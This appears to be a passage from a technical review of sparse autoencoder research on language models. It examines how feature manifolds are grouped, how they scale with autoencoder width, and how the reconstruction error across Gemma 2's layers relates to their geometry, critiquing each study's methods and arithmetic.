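Part of this agreement follows from accurate reconstruction, because any SAE that reconstructs hot and cold prompts well must give them different activations. The result would be more informative with a control, such as an equally narrow set of prompts about a concept with discrete values. It still shows that two SAEs can represent a concept similarly even when their individual latents differ, so a low match between decoder directions isn't enough to call a dictionary unreliable.

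The decoder directions of SpaDE matched the others especially poorly. SpaDE's units are points in activation space, and it reconstructs each vector as a weighted average of a few of them. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such a method can't isolate one manifold when several are always present together. Suppose every input contains a point on a circle plus a second feature of length at least 1 in a perpendicular subspace. Any unit near the data also includes the second feature, so it is about 1 or more away from the circle. An ordinary SAE avoids this because its latents add up, and one feature's latents can be separated from another's.

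### Grouping latents by when they are active

Inspecting a concept's latents one by one works only if someone has already chosen the concept. Finding new manifolds requires grouping latents without labels. Bhalla and colleagues propose grouping them by their patterns of activity rather than by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, for two reasons. If a few latents capture a manifold, their directions may be almost perpendicular, and if latents tile it, those for neighbouring regions needn't point in similar directions either.

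Raw counts of joint activity have problems of their own. A latent that is active on most tokens is active together with everything. Two unrelated latents can also be active together because both respond to the same kind of document. The researchers try to remove these effects with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets and neuroscientists later applied to groups of neurons. For each input, let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model assigns each pattern of activity the probability

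p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together when the states of all other latents are held fixed, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A coupling of zero means that neither latent gives any further information about the other.

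With only two latents, the coupling is

J = ¼ ln( P(both) · P(neither) / (P(only the first) · P(only the second)) )

Suppose two features are each active on 1% of inputs. Their Ising coupling J is 0 if they are independent and 1.32 if half of their active inputs coincide. If they are never active together, J goes to minus infinity, while their ordinary correlation is only −0.01. The Ising coupling therefore shows the mutual exclusion that tiling produces much more clearly than correlation does.

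The signs of the couplings should then show how an SAE represents a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs over all pairs of latents in a group. A small group with an average near 1 indicates capture, because its latents are active together. A large group with an average near −1 indicates shattering, and a large group with mixed signs indicates dilution.

This test also has trouble with opposite latents. If four latents represent a circle along two axes, the two opposite pairs are never active together, while the other four pairs should have positive couplings. The average is about 0.33, which looks more like dilution than capture even though the group is compact.

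Mutual exclusion is hard to establish for rare latents. If two independent latents are each active on one token in 10,000, they coincide about once in 100 million tokens, so never seeing them together is little evidence that they exclude each other. A more common latent for the whole concept would help, because one could look for exclusion only among the inputs on which that latent is active.

### A search without labels

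The full search has four steps:

1. Record which latents are active on each of many inputs.
2. Fit the couplings by predicting each latent's state from all the others, with a penalty that favours having few couplings.
3. Divide the latents into communities with strong couplings inside them, whether positive or negative.
4. Keep the communities whose activations vary mainly along a few principal components.

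On the synthetic data, this recovered groups that matched the true manifolds, even for some SAEs that hadn't captured those manifolds. The groups were less clear when very few latents could be active, and they fragmented when many could.

In Llama, the researchers applied the search to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and an average of 64 active per token. Temperature, colours and political bias appeared as separate communities. The researchers also found a manifold they hadn't looked for, which orders scientific text by uncertainty (the degree of measurement error and imprecision).

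The uncertainty manifold is an interesting lead, but it has less support than the concepts chosen in advance. There were no texts with known degrees of uncertainty to compare it with, and the steering check covered five other concepts. The paper doesn't list days among the communities the search recovered, although days are one of the best-studied manifolds in language models.

Grouping latents by their patterns of activity can also mislead. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested two related ways of grouping latents after training, one of which used partial correlations, the counterpart of Ising couplings for continuous values. Concepts that often occurred together could be placed in the same group. Controlling for other latents removes the effect of a shared cause only if some latent represents that cause.

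Which latents are active together also depends on context. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the latents active on a noun with those active on the same noun after one to five adjectives, as in "shovel" and "yellow shovel". Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's original latents. For many of these, the encoder's value had only fallen to around the threshold, which the Ising model treats the same as complete absence. A coupling averages over contexts, so latents that form a stable group in one kind of text may not do so in another. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of search a workaround until better autoencoders are available.

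### Nine latents and five measures

The evidence against decoder cosine comes from a comparison of five measures. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperature, and calculated the similarity of every pair under each measure. A successful measure would give high values within each concept and low values between concepts, producing three bright blocks along the diagonal of a 9-by-9 grid.

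| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | The latents' directions | No clear blocks |
| Pearson correlation | How strongly both are active on the same inputs | No clear blocks |
| Pointwise mutual information | Joint activity relative to chance | Not among the clearest |
| Conditional co-activation | How often one is active when the other is | Clear blocks |
| Ising coupling | Direct dependence, given all other latents | Clear blocks |

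They conclude that belonging to a manifold depends on which latents are active together, not on their decoder directions. This is a lot to conclude from nine latents, which form 36 pairs, only nine of them within a concept. Conditional co-activation would be near zero for latents that shatter a manifold, so its success suggests that the chosen latents overlap a good deal. The comparison may therefore be weak evidence about shattered manifolds, where Ising couplings should have the greatest advantage over simpler measures of activity.

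The test also requires every pair in a group to be similar. Any three days on the idealised weekday ring would fail, because at least one pair has a negative cosine. Seven of the 35 ways to choose three days include no adjacent days; Monday, Wednesday and Friday is one example.

The graph method of Engels and colleagues needs only links between neighbours, and keeping only three of the seven latents removes the links that connect the ring. A fair comparison would have to run the clustering method on all the latents for each concept.

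The choice of latents may have put cosine at a further disadvantage. The three latents for each concept came from the supervised selection, which appears to be the greedy procedure used for restricted R². That procedure subtracts what each direction explains before choosing the next. If a candidate has a cosine of 0.9 with a direction already chosen, only 19% of the candidate's squared length is perpendicular to that direction, so it has little left to contribute. The selection therefore tends to skip latents with similar decoder directions, which would lower the cosines measured in the comparison.

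The comparison also treats negative couplings and negative cosines differently. The search counts a strong negative coupling as a link. Taking the absolute values of the cosines would similarly raise the average within the ideal ring from −0.17 to 0.58, far above the value for unrelated latents, but it wouldn't help with perpendicular latents that capture a manifold together.

That last case is the strongest part of the challenge, because two perpendicular latents that span a plane have a cosine of 0, the same as two unrelated latents. No threshold or clustering rule can distinguish the two cases by cosine alone. A cluster search based on decoder directions can therefore miss such manifolds, as it can miss rippled ones, so finding few isn't good evidence that few exist.

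Despite this comparison, decoder directions can still carry information about manifolds. The circles that Engels and colleagues found are direct examples, and the clusters that Li and colleagues obtained from decoder cosine in Gemma 2 2B matched clusters based on joint activity far better than chance. Similar directions also tend to have related meanings in Llama 3.1 8B. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a large set of SAEs for this model, started from a latent for historical disasters and collected its closest neighbours in three SAEs. All 36 latents concerned wars, pandemics, natural disasters or other harm. Cosine is therefore a reasonable way to find candidate manifolds, though a shared topic could explain this cluster without any manifold.

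Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways of plotting days and colours using the three latents selected for each concept. Projecting the original activation vectors onto the subspace spanned by the three decoder directions gave a more faithful picture than plotting the latents' activations or the partial reconstructions. So even when cosine similarity doesn't identify which latents belong together, their decoder directions can still show where the manifold is.

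## A simulated autoencoder with 100 million latents

Spreading one concept over many latents is a problem only if those latents could have represented something else. Michaud and colleagues modeled this competition as an SAE dividing a fixed number of latents among the features in its data. In their simulation, one manifold takes up about 97% of an SAE's 100 million latents, and the SAE finds only 3 million features. Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on two exponents that nobody has measured well.

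### How the error falls with width

Wider SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, and the improvement is regular enough to fit with a formula called a scaling law. The simplest is a power law, in which the error is proportional to N^(−s), so every doubling of the width N removes the same percentage of the error. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports values of the exponent s between 0.12 and 0.17 for SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.16 for cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reconstruct the outputs of several layers. At 0.16, a doubling removes about 10% of the error.

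*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) fits a more detailed law to TopK SAEs on GPT-4:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln N − 0.042 ln k · ln N) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term is a power law in N. Its exponent is 0.017 + 0.042 ln k, where k is the number of active latents, which gives 0.16 at k = 32 and 0.22 at k = 128. The second term is a floor that adding latents doesn't lower unless k also rises. At k = 32 the floor is 0.20, and the formula gives a total error of 0.36 for an SAE with a million latents, so more than half of that error would remain at any width.

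Templeton and colleagues found that the training loss of their L1 SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet fell roughly as a power law in compute, provided they chose the best combination of width and training time for each amount of compute. They used this trend to plan their largest run.

A falling loss doesn't show whether the added latents represent new features or reconstruct features the SAE already had with slightly lower loss.

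### Common concepts get latents first

Templeton and colleagues also examined which concepts had their own latents. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they ran a prompt that ended with the concept's name and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept.

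Larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live latents. The frequencies were rough because they came from text searches, and a search for the element lead also finds the verb.

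An SAE without a latent for a concept may still represent it by combining others. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Frequency could also matter because an SAE needs enough examples of a concept to learn it, regardless of the best way to allocate its latents.

### Dividing N latents among features

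The allocation model omits the learning process and finds the division of latents among features that gives the lowest loss. Suppose feature i is present in a fraction pᵢ of inputs, the SAE gives it nᵢ latents, and the feature's loss curve is Lᵢ(nᵢ).

Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent is active only when one particular feature is present, and that its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace. They also assume that the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. The loss on an input then splits into one term for each feature present. The sparsity penalty splits because each active latent belongs to a single feature. The squared error splits by Pythagoras' theorem, because the errors on different features are perpendicular. Averaged over all inputs, the loss is

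p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + … = Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N

so training an SAE reduces to choosing the nᵢ.

Real SAEs violate all of these assumptions to some extent. With absorption or composition, one latent represents two features, and in superposition the subspaces overlap. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge absorption and overlapping subspaces but leave them out to keep the model simple.

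The model describes TopK SAEs less well than SAEs with a sparsity penalty. In a TopK SAE, all the features present in an input must share the same k active latents, so the loss on one feature depends on which others are present. The model also assumes that training finds the best allocation of latents. In the largest Sonnet SAE, 65% of the latents were dead, and a good allocation would have used them for some of the thousands of concepts that had no latent.

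### When one latent is enough

For a feature that is either absent or present at strength 1, the loss curve is a step from 1 down to the penalty λ. The first latent reduces the expected loss by pᵢ(1 − λ) and a second doesn't reduce it further, so the best allocation gives one latent to each of the N most common features. This allocation roughly matches the order in which concepts appeared in the Sonnet SAEs.

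To get a scaling law from this, Michaud and colleagues assume that frequency falls with rank as

pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α))

The exponent α describes how quickly features become rare. If α is 0.5, the 1,000th most common feature appears 32 times as often as the 10,000th, and if α is 0.07, about 12 times as often. The total frequency of all features beyond rank N is proportional to N^(−α), so the part of the loss that latents can remove also falls as N^(−α).

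### When every feature can be tiled

Michaud and colleagues adapted a model from Brill (2024), *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, for features that benefit from more than one latent. Brill models how a neural network divides its capacity among tasks. He describes natural data with percolation theory, which studies the clusters that form when neighbouring points are linked at random. At a critical density of links, cluster sizes follow a power law. Brill treats each cluster as a separate task for the network.

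Within a cluster, the network has to approximate a function on a manifold. Sharma and Kaplan (2022), in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, argue that the error then falls as a power of the network's size, with an exponent of about 4 divided by the manifold's intrinsic dimension. Brill combines the two power laws, one across clusters and one within each. In the SAE version, features take the place of clusters and latents take the place of units of capacity. Every feature has the same per-feature loss curve:

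L(n) = n^(−β)

At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the loss, so the last latent on every feature must save the same amount. For feature i, that saving is about β · pᵢ · nᵢ^(−(1+β)). Setting it equal for all features gives

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

Let D be the rank of the rarest feature that gets a latent, which is also the number of features the SAE finds. That feature has about one latent, so feature i has about (D/i)^γ, and the total is

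N ≈ D^γ · (1 + 2^(−γ) + 3^(−γ) + … + D^(−γ))

If α is smaller than β, γ is below 1 and the sum in parentheses keeps growing with D, at a rate that makes N proportional to D. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, a large SAE finds about one feature for every four latents at any width. The loss falls as N^(−α), with the same exponent as when every feature needed one latent.

If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant, however many features there are. N then grows as D^γ, which means that

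D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

The exponent is below 1, so the number of features per latent falls towards zero as the SAE gets wider. The loss falls as N^(−β), mostly because the SAE reconstructs common features slightly better. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological.

With β = 0.05, the slope measured on thin hyperspheres, and α = 0.5, the exponent is 0.7. An autoencoder with ten times as many latents then learns about 5 times as many features, and one with a hundred times as many learns about 25 times as many. If α is 0.07 instead, ten times the latents yield about 9.6 times the features. This case also meets the definition of pathological, since β is less than α, but the shortfall is only about 4% and would be hard to notice.

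Brill tested the allocation rule on simulated clusters, using nearest-neighbour models with α = 1 and the equivalent of β = 0.5. The predicted allocation was close to the best of 2,000 random ones, and the error fell as predicted. This supports the mathematics in the pathological regime, but it provides little evidence about real data because the clusters came from the same theory.

### A single manifold among discrete features

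A single manifold can cause the problem. In the simulation by Michaud and colleagues, only the most common feature was a manifold, with the loss curve n^(−β), and every other feature needed exactly one latent. With α set to 0.5 and β much smaller, a large SAE used most of its latents on the manifold, and an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

Setting β = 0.05 reproduces this figure by hand. With frequencies measured relative to the most common feature, if the manifold already has n latents, adding another would reduce the loss by 0.05 · n^(−1.05), while a latent for the next undiscovered feature would reduce it by D^(−1.5). The two are equal when D is about 7.4 · n^0.7. With 100 million latents in total, this puts 97 million on the manifold and leaves 2.9 million for everything else. With 1 million latents, the SAE would find about 108,000 features, or 11 for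 every 100 latents.

The result depends heavily on α. The same calculation, with 100 million latents and β = 0.05, gives:

| α | Features found | Latents on the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 92 million | 8% |
| 0.34 | 15 million | 85% |
| 0.5 | 2.9 million | 97% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 million | 99.5% |

The number of features found also depends on how much of the manifold's loss follows the slow curve. If the whole loss falls as n^(−0.05), the first 1,000 latents remove only 29% of it. The loss fell faster at first on the toy manifolds. On a thin hypersphere in eight dimensions with λ = 0.1, 16 latents can reduce the loss from 1 to about 0.23. If only a quarter of the manifold's loss followed the slow curve, 100 million latents would find about 7 million features instead of 3 million. The growth exponent would still be 0.7, so widening the SAE would still bring diminishing returns.

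### Curves need fewer latents than high-dimensional surfaces

The slope of 0.05 is a doubtful value for β. It describes the total loss on the thin hyperspheres, which includes a minimum penalty of about 0.1 that no number of latents can remove. Allocation depends only on how much the next latent reduces the loss, so the relevant exponent is that of the loss above this minimum.

On the idealised circle with an L1 penalty, the excess penalty falls as 1/n², so β = 2. The same reasoning extends to other manifolds. If n latents cover a manifold of intrinsic dimension m, the gaps between neighbours shrink as n^(−1/m). The excess penalty is proportional to the square of the gap, so β is about 2/m. This gives 2 for any smooth curve, 1 for a surface and 0.29 for the seven-dimensional surface of a hypersphere in eight dimensions.

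In this model, a curve therefore can't take a growing share of an SAE's latents at any of the proposed values of α. If a thin circle is the most common feature, with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the best allocation gives it only about 900 latents by the time the SAE has found a million discrete features. Days of the week, years and character counts are all roughly one-dimensional, so they would need similarly few latents. Only manifolds with more than 2/α intrinsic dimensions would take a growing share, which means more than 4 dimensions at α = 0.5 and more than 28 at α = 0.07.

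Michaud and colleagues don't report this calculation, and it assumes a fixed intensity and the best possible activations for every input. But it suggests that the well-studied manifolds are not the source of the problem. If real SAEs are in the pathological regime, the likely cause is a common feature that varies in many ways at once, and no one has identified such a feature in a language model.

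### Estimating α from firing rates

Michaud and colleagues made two rough estimates of α. For the first, they sorted the latents of a few Gemma Scope SAEs by how often each was active. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, activation frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in an SAE with about 16,000 latents, and −0.57 in one with about 32,000. They concluded that α would be roughly 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent corresponded to one feature.

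That conclusion doesn't seem to follow from their definition, which has frequency falling as i^(−(1+α)). Under it, a slope of −0.74 implies an α of −0.26, and a slope of −0.57 implies −0.43. The estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 apparently takes the size of the slope as α. A negative α can't hold for an unlimited number of features, because their frequencies would add up to infinity. Over a limited range, it would mean that frequency falls slowly, which makes it more worthwhile to allocate latents to new features. Taken at face value, the measurement is evidence against the pathological regime.

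It probably shouldn't be taken at face value, because latents and features don't match one to one. Absorption lowers the firing rate of general latents, and tiling splits one common feature across many rarer latents. Michaud and colleagues mention both, along with latents that combine several features.

The rates are more useful for checking the model's predictions. If every feature were a manifold with β = 0.05, a feature 1,000 times as common as another would get about 720 times as many latents. If a similar number of latents were active at each point of both manifolds, a latent on the common one would fire only 1.4 times as often as a latent on the rare one, so nearly all the latents in the SAE would have similar firing rates. In Gemma Scope, the rates fell by a factor of 14 to 30 between the 100th latent and the 10,000th, so this extreme case looks unlikely there. A few large manifolds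 could still hold blocks of latents with similar rates.

### Estimating α from the scaling of language models

The second estimate, which Michaud and colleagues call "highly speculative", uses the scaling laws of language models themselves. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* proposes that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, or "quanta", which it learns in order of how often they are useful. If quanta are the same as features, the exponent with which a model's loss falls as it grows should equal α. Published measurements of that exponent include 0.07 and 0.34.

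These two values lead to very different outcomes in the table above, and converting them to α is also uncertain. The conversion assumes that the number of quanta a network can learn is proportional to its number of parameters, which Brill doubts is generally true. His theory predicts α = 1, far above either measurement. But he calculates that if capacity grows with network width instead of parameter count, an α of 1 would appear as an exponent of 0.387 in the Chinchilla models, where the measured value is 0.34. Under the same conversion, 0.34 would imply an α of about 0.9.

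If networks allocate capacity as Brill describes, their loss falls at a rate set by the smaller of two exponents, α and the exponent for approximating a single manifold. The measured exponent would then be only a lower limit for α, and a higher α makes the pathological regime more likely.

### Why the SAE scaling laws don't settle it

The same ambiguity affects the scaling laws of SAEs. In the allocation model, the loss falls as N^(−α) in one regime and N^(−β) in the other, so the measured exponent is the smaller of the two. An exponent of 0.16 could mean that α is 0.16 and manifolds are harmless, or that β is 0.16 and α is larger. In this model, α and β can't both be 0.5 or more, because doubling the width would then remove about 30% or more of the removable loss.

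Neither reading fits the GPT-4 results well. The exponent rises from 0.16 to 0.22 as k goes from 32 to 128, but α is supposed to be a property of the network's features, so it shouldn't depend on how many latents the SAE may activate. These laws also describe reconstruction error at a fixed k, while the model's loss includes a sparsity penalty.

The concept frequencies in Claude 3 Sonnet are ambiguous too. In the theoretical model, the frequency of the rarest feature with a latent falls as N^(−(1+γ)), where γ is the smaller of α and β. The number of live latents rose about twelvefold from the smallest Sonnet SAE to the largest. If γ were 0.5, this threshold frequency should have fallen 3.5 times further than in inverse proportion to the number of latents. If γ were 0.05, the extra factor would be only 1.1. Templeton and colleagues found that the curves for the three SAEs roughly overlapped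 after they rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, which favours a small γ. But the overlap doesn't show whether the small exponent is α, which would be good news, or β, which would be bad news.

### If the loss curves level off

All of this matters only if the loss on common manifolds keeps falling as latents are added. When Michaud and colleagues let the intensity of their toy features vary, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension. In the allocation model, such manifolds use a fixed number of latents, and the rest remain available for other features. Even if every feature spanned eight dimensions and needed 16 latents, an SAE with ten times as many latents would still find ten times as many features.

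Michaud and colleagues therefore leave the question open, but they think manifolds are probably manageable if real features vary in intensity as their toy features did and ripples don't change the result.

Later work on real models gives some support to the idea that a manifold uses a fixed number of latents, whatever the size of the SAE. The character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't get narrower in larger dictionaries. The dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B is compatible with this, because a manifold can use more latents than necessary without using more as the SAE grows.

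A more direct test would be to train SAEs of one design at many widths and count the latents on a known manifold in each. If the manifold needs only a fixed number of latents, the count should level off. In the pathological regime, the count for the most common manifolds should grow almost in proportion to N. In the intermediate case, where α is smaller than β but the loss keeps falling, the count should grow more slowly than N.

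Synthetic data could help with the other unknown, since α would be known in advance. *Progress update synthetic models of natural data*, a LessWrong post, describes an effort to build such datasets from the percolation model, with features that are sparse, hierarchical, low-dimensional and power-law distributed. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) instead looks for the influence of manifolds in how SAE scaling laws vary across layers.

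## Reconstruction error across the layers of Gemma 2

Comparing many layers might show whether manifolds limit an SAE's performance, which a scaling law for one layer can't do. If curved features make activations hard to reconstruct, larger SAEs should help less at layers with more complicated geometry. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, and found a strong relationship. However, they measured the geometry of whole layers, and a layer can look curved even if none of its features are.

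### A scaling law with a floor

The law has the same form as the one for SAEs on GPT-4:

L = A(k) · N^(−α(k)) + B(k)

L is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared length of the activation vector, averaged over tokens after dropping the highest and lowest 5% of values. The exponent α sets how fast the first term shrinks as the width N grows, and the floor B is the error that would remain at unlimited width with k active latents. This α is different from the α in the allocation model. For GPT-4 at k = 50, the published law gives an α of 0.18 and a floor of 0.19.

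Estimating a floor takes at least three widths, because two points can't distinguish a slow power law from a fast one that is levelling off. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents in the 2B model and about 16,000 and 128,000 in the 9B model. In the first stage of the analysis, Zaher and colleagues therefore leave the floor out and fit each layer with

ln L = c₀ + c₁ ln N + c₂ ln k + c₃ ln N · ln k

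so that α(k) = −(c₁ + c₃ ln k). In practice, α(50) is the slope of a line between the two widths. Among three layers of the 2B model, it ranges from 0.12 to 0.23. Quadrupling the width therefore removes 15% of the error at one of these layers and 27% at another.

The second stage is a linear regression that predicts each layer's α(50) from the layer's geometry.

### Four measures of a layer's geometry

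The geometry comes from 50,000 activation vectors per layer, taken from different documents than the ones used to measure the error. Each measure compares a point with its nearest neighbours and then averages over the layer:

- Intrinsic dimension depends on how much further away the second-nearest neighbour is than the nearest. In d dimensions, the median ratio of the two distances is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line and 1.035 in 20 dimensions.
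- Curvature depends on how well a flat patch fits a small and a large neighbourhood. For the 30 nearest neighbours and again for the 200 nearest, the method finds the share of variance outside the leading principal components, keeping as many components as the estimated intrinsic dimension. The score is the increase from the small neighbourhood to the large one. A flat patch should fit both equally well, while a curved surface bends away from it.
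- Tangent variation measures how much the best-fitting flat patches at neighbouring points tilt relative to each other, from 0 (parallel) to 1 (perpendicular).
- Heterogeneity is the standard deviation of the intrinsic dimension among nearby points.

The curvature score also responds to noise. A flat cloud of points spread equally over thousands of dimensions would score about 0.3, out of a maximum of 1, although it isn't curved. Thirty neighbours differ from the central point in at most 30 directions, so 20 principal components miss only about 15% of the variance. With 200 neighbours, they miss about 45%.

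This is a problem because SAEs also reconstruct noise poorly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reported an exponent of 0.04 for SAEs trained on pure Gaussian noise, compared with about 0.26 for activations from GPT-2 Small. A layer with more noise could therefore have both a higher curvature score and a lower α. Zaher and colleagues expect noise to act through intrinsic dimension and treat curvature as a separate cause, but their curvature score may not distinguish curvature from noise.

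### Predicting the exponent

Curvature alone appears to predict α(50) well, explaining 98% of its variation across the layers of the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. When each layer is left out in turn and predicted from the rest, the figures are 98% and 87%.

Leaving out one layer is an easy test, though, because adjacent layers have almost the same α. The researchers therefore also divided the layers into four consecutive blocks and predicted each block from the other three, leaving out the layers next to it. They compared the predictions from geometry with those from curves that used only a layer's depth. For this comparison, they took the slope directly between the two widths and measured the error on Wikipedia text.

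| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, all layers | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, cubic curve | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, cubic spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The numbers are R², the share of variation explained. A negative value means the predictions were worse than guessing the average for every layer. The depth curves match the layers they were fitted to very well, but they fail on whole blocks of held-out layers, where predictions from geometry are much more accurate.

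The failure of the depth curves isn't surprising, because a polynomial has to extrapolate when the first or last block is missing, and polynomials extrapolate badly (a quartic curve scored −17.7 in the 2B model). Geometry has an advantage because it is measured at each held-out layer. Other quantities measured there might do equally well, such as the average length of the activation vectors or the share of variance in the first hundred principal components. Comparing geometry with those would better test whether curvature in particular matters.

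The 68 layers also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. A spline in depth explains all but 1.5% of the variation in α in the 2B model and all but 0.8% in the 9B model, and geometry doesn't predict the remainder on held-out blocks. In another test, Zaher and colleagues shifted the sequence of exponents along the layers, so that each layer's geometry was paired with another layer's α. The true alignment fit better than every shifted one in both models, giving p = 0.038 for the 2B model and 0.024 for the 9B model, the lowest values possible with so few shifts.

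All of this evidence is correlational, because nobody can change a Gemma layer's curvature and leave everything else alone. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) reports that an intervention to make groups of local representations easier to separate improved an SAE's reconstruction. This supports the general idea that geometry affects reconstruction, but not the specific claim about curvature.

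### Curved layers without curved features

The geometry of a layer does not reliably indicate the geometry of its features. Suppose every feature were a single direction with varying intensity. Each combination of active features would then fill a flat region of activation space, and different combinations would fill regions at angles to each other. If nearby points came from different combinations, the tangent variation would be high and the curvature score could be too, so the layer would look curved even though none of its feature manifolds were.

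Curved features can also produce a layer that an SAE reconstructs easily. Suppose ten circular features are active and their circles lie in perpendicular planes. Their sum has intrinsic dimension 10 and is curved everywhere, yet an SAE with four latents per circle can reconstruct it exactly, with at most 20 latents active at a time. So we can't infer from the layer-wide relationship how many latents a feature manifold uses, or whether this leaves fewer for other features.

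### 150 synthetic manifolds

Curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together across Gemma's layers, so the regressions can't separate their effects. Zaher and colleagues addressed this with 150 synthetic manifolds whose dimension and curvature they set independently. Each point has d coordinates z, and its position in a 128-dimensional space is

x(z) = Uz + (a/√256) · Σ vⱼ cos(wⱼ · z + φⱼ), summed over 256 waves

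The first term is a flat d-dimensional sheet. The second bends the sheet with cosine waves of random direction and phase, and the amplitude a controls how strongly the sheet bends. They chose d between 4 and 16 and a between about 0.3 and 5, and left 13 sheets exactly flat. For each manifold, they trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents at five widths from 256 to 4,096.

| Quantity predicted | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
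|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which the error falls with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error at 4,096 latents | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The values are again R², for the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions. Dimension mostly determined how quickly reconstruction improved as the SAEs got wider, while curvature was the better predictor of the error remaining in the widest SAE. The SAEs reconstructed the flat sheets almost perfectly, as one would expect, because a flat sheet with 16 dimensions needs two latents per dimension and at most 16 active at once.

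This is the best causal evidence in the paper, but the setting is much simpler than a language model. Each SAE had only one manifold to reconstruct, so no other features competed for its latents. The regression also used the known amplitude a instead of the curvature score from Gemma, so it doesn't show that the score measures curvature.

### Does curvature create a true floor?

Zaher and colleagues argue that a manifold's curvature can cause reconstruction error that unlimited width wouldn't remove. Close to any point, a manifold resembles a flat plane, and it departs from that plane by an amount proportional to its curvature times the squared distance from the point. Any k active latents span a flat subspace, which can't match the manifold's curve. They argue that the error remains as long as k is less than d + d(d+1)/2, which is the largest number of dimensions a d-dimensional surface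 can bend through, to a second-order approximation.

The argument does not account for an SAE's ability to use different latents at different points. On the unit circle with one active latent, the largest error goes to zero as N grows, even though the circle's curvature stays the same. As the decoder directions get closer together, the distance in the argument and the error both shrink. The condition on k is also too strict for some manifolds. It would require 65 active latents for the sum of ten circles, but 20 are enough.

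The error can fall very slowly even if it has no floor. In d dimensions, the spacing between N directions shrinks as N^(−1/d). The departure from flatness shrinks as the square of the spacing, and the squared error as the fourth power of the spacing, so L falls as N^(−4/d), the exponent that Sharma and Kaplan derived for neural networks. In this calculation, curvature multiplies the error but doesn't change the exponent. The results of the synthetic experiment roughly match this, so they don't require a floor. For d = 16, going from 256 to 4,096 latents would only halve the error, which could easily look like levelling off in a plot over that range.

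The calculation assumes ideal activations, and a real encoder may do worse, but it gives a plausible range of exponents for Gemma. At the six layers with the most SAEs, the estimated intrinsic dimension runs from about 15 to 26, which corresponds to exponents of 0.27 and 0.15 respectively. The slopes measured at three of those layers were 0.12 to 0.23.

The abstract of *The Geometric Wall* for ICML, a machine-learning conference, says that any sparse linear approximation of a curved manifold must leave an irreducible error. The latest version of the paper weakens this claim. Its abstract says only that such approximations can leave an irreducible error, and its conclusion describes the wall as a residual that extra width "reduces only slowly over the widths we can train". The conclusion leaves open whether the residual would remain at unlimited width.

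### The floors at six layers

Each Gemma model has three "showcase" layers (5, 12 and 19 in the 2B model, and 9, 20 and 31 in the 9B model) with SAEs of up to seven widths, which let Zaher and colleagues fit the full law. Within each model, layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. The layers would fall in this order by chance one time in six for one model and one time in 36 for both, so the evidence is suggestive, as the paper says.

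In the 2B model, α is almost the same at all three layers, between 0.38 and 0.40, when the fitted formula includes a floor, but falls from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rises when it doesn't. For these numbers to agree, the floor would have to make up about 46% of the error at 65,000 latents at the least curved layer and about 76% at the most curved. On this reading, curvature predicts α in the main regression largely because a high floor flattens the slope between two widths.

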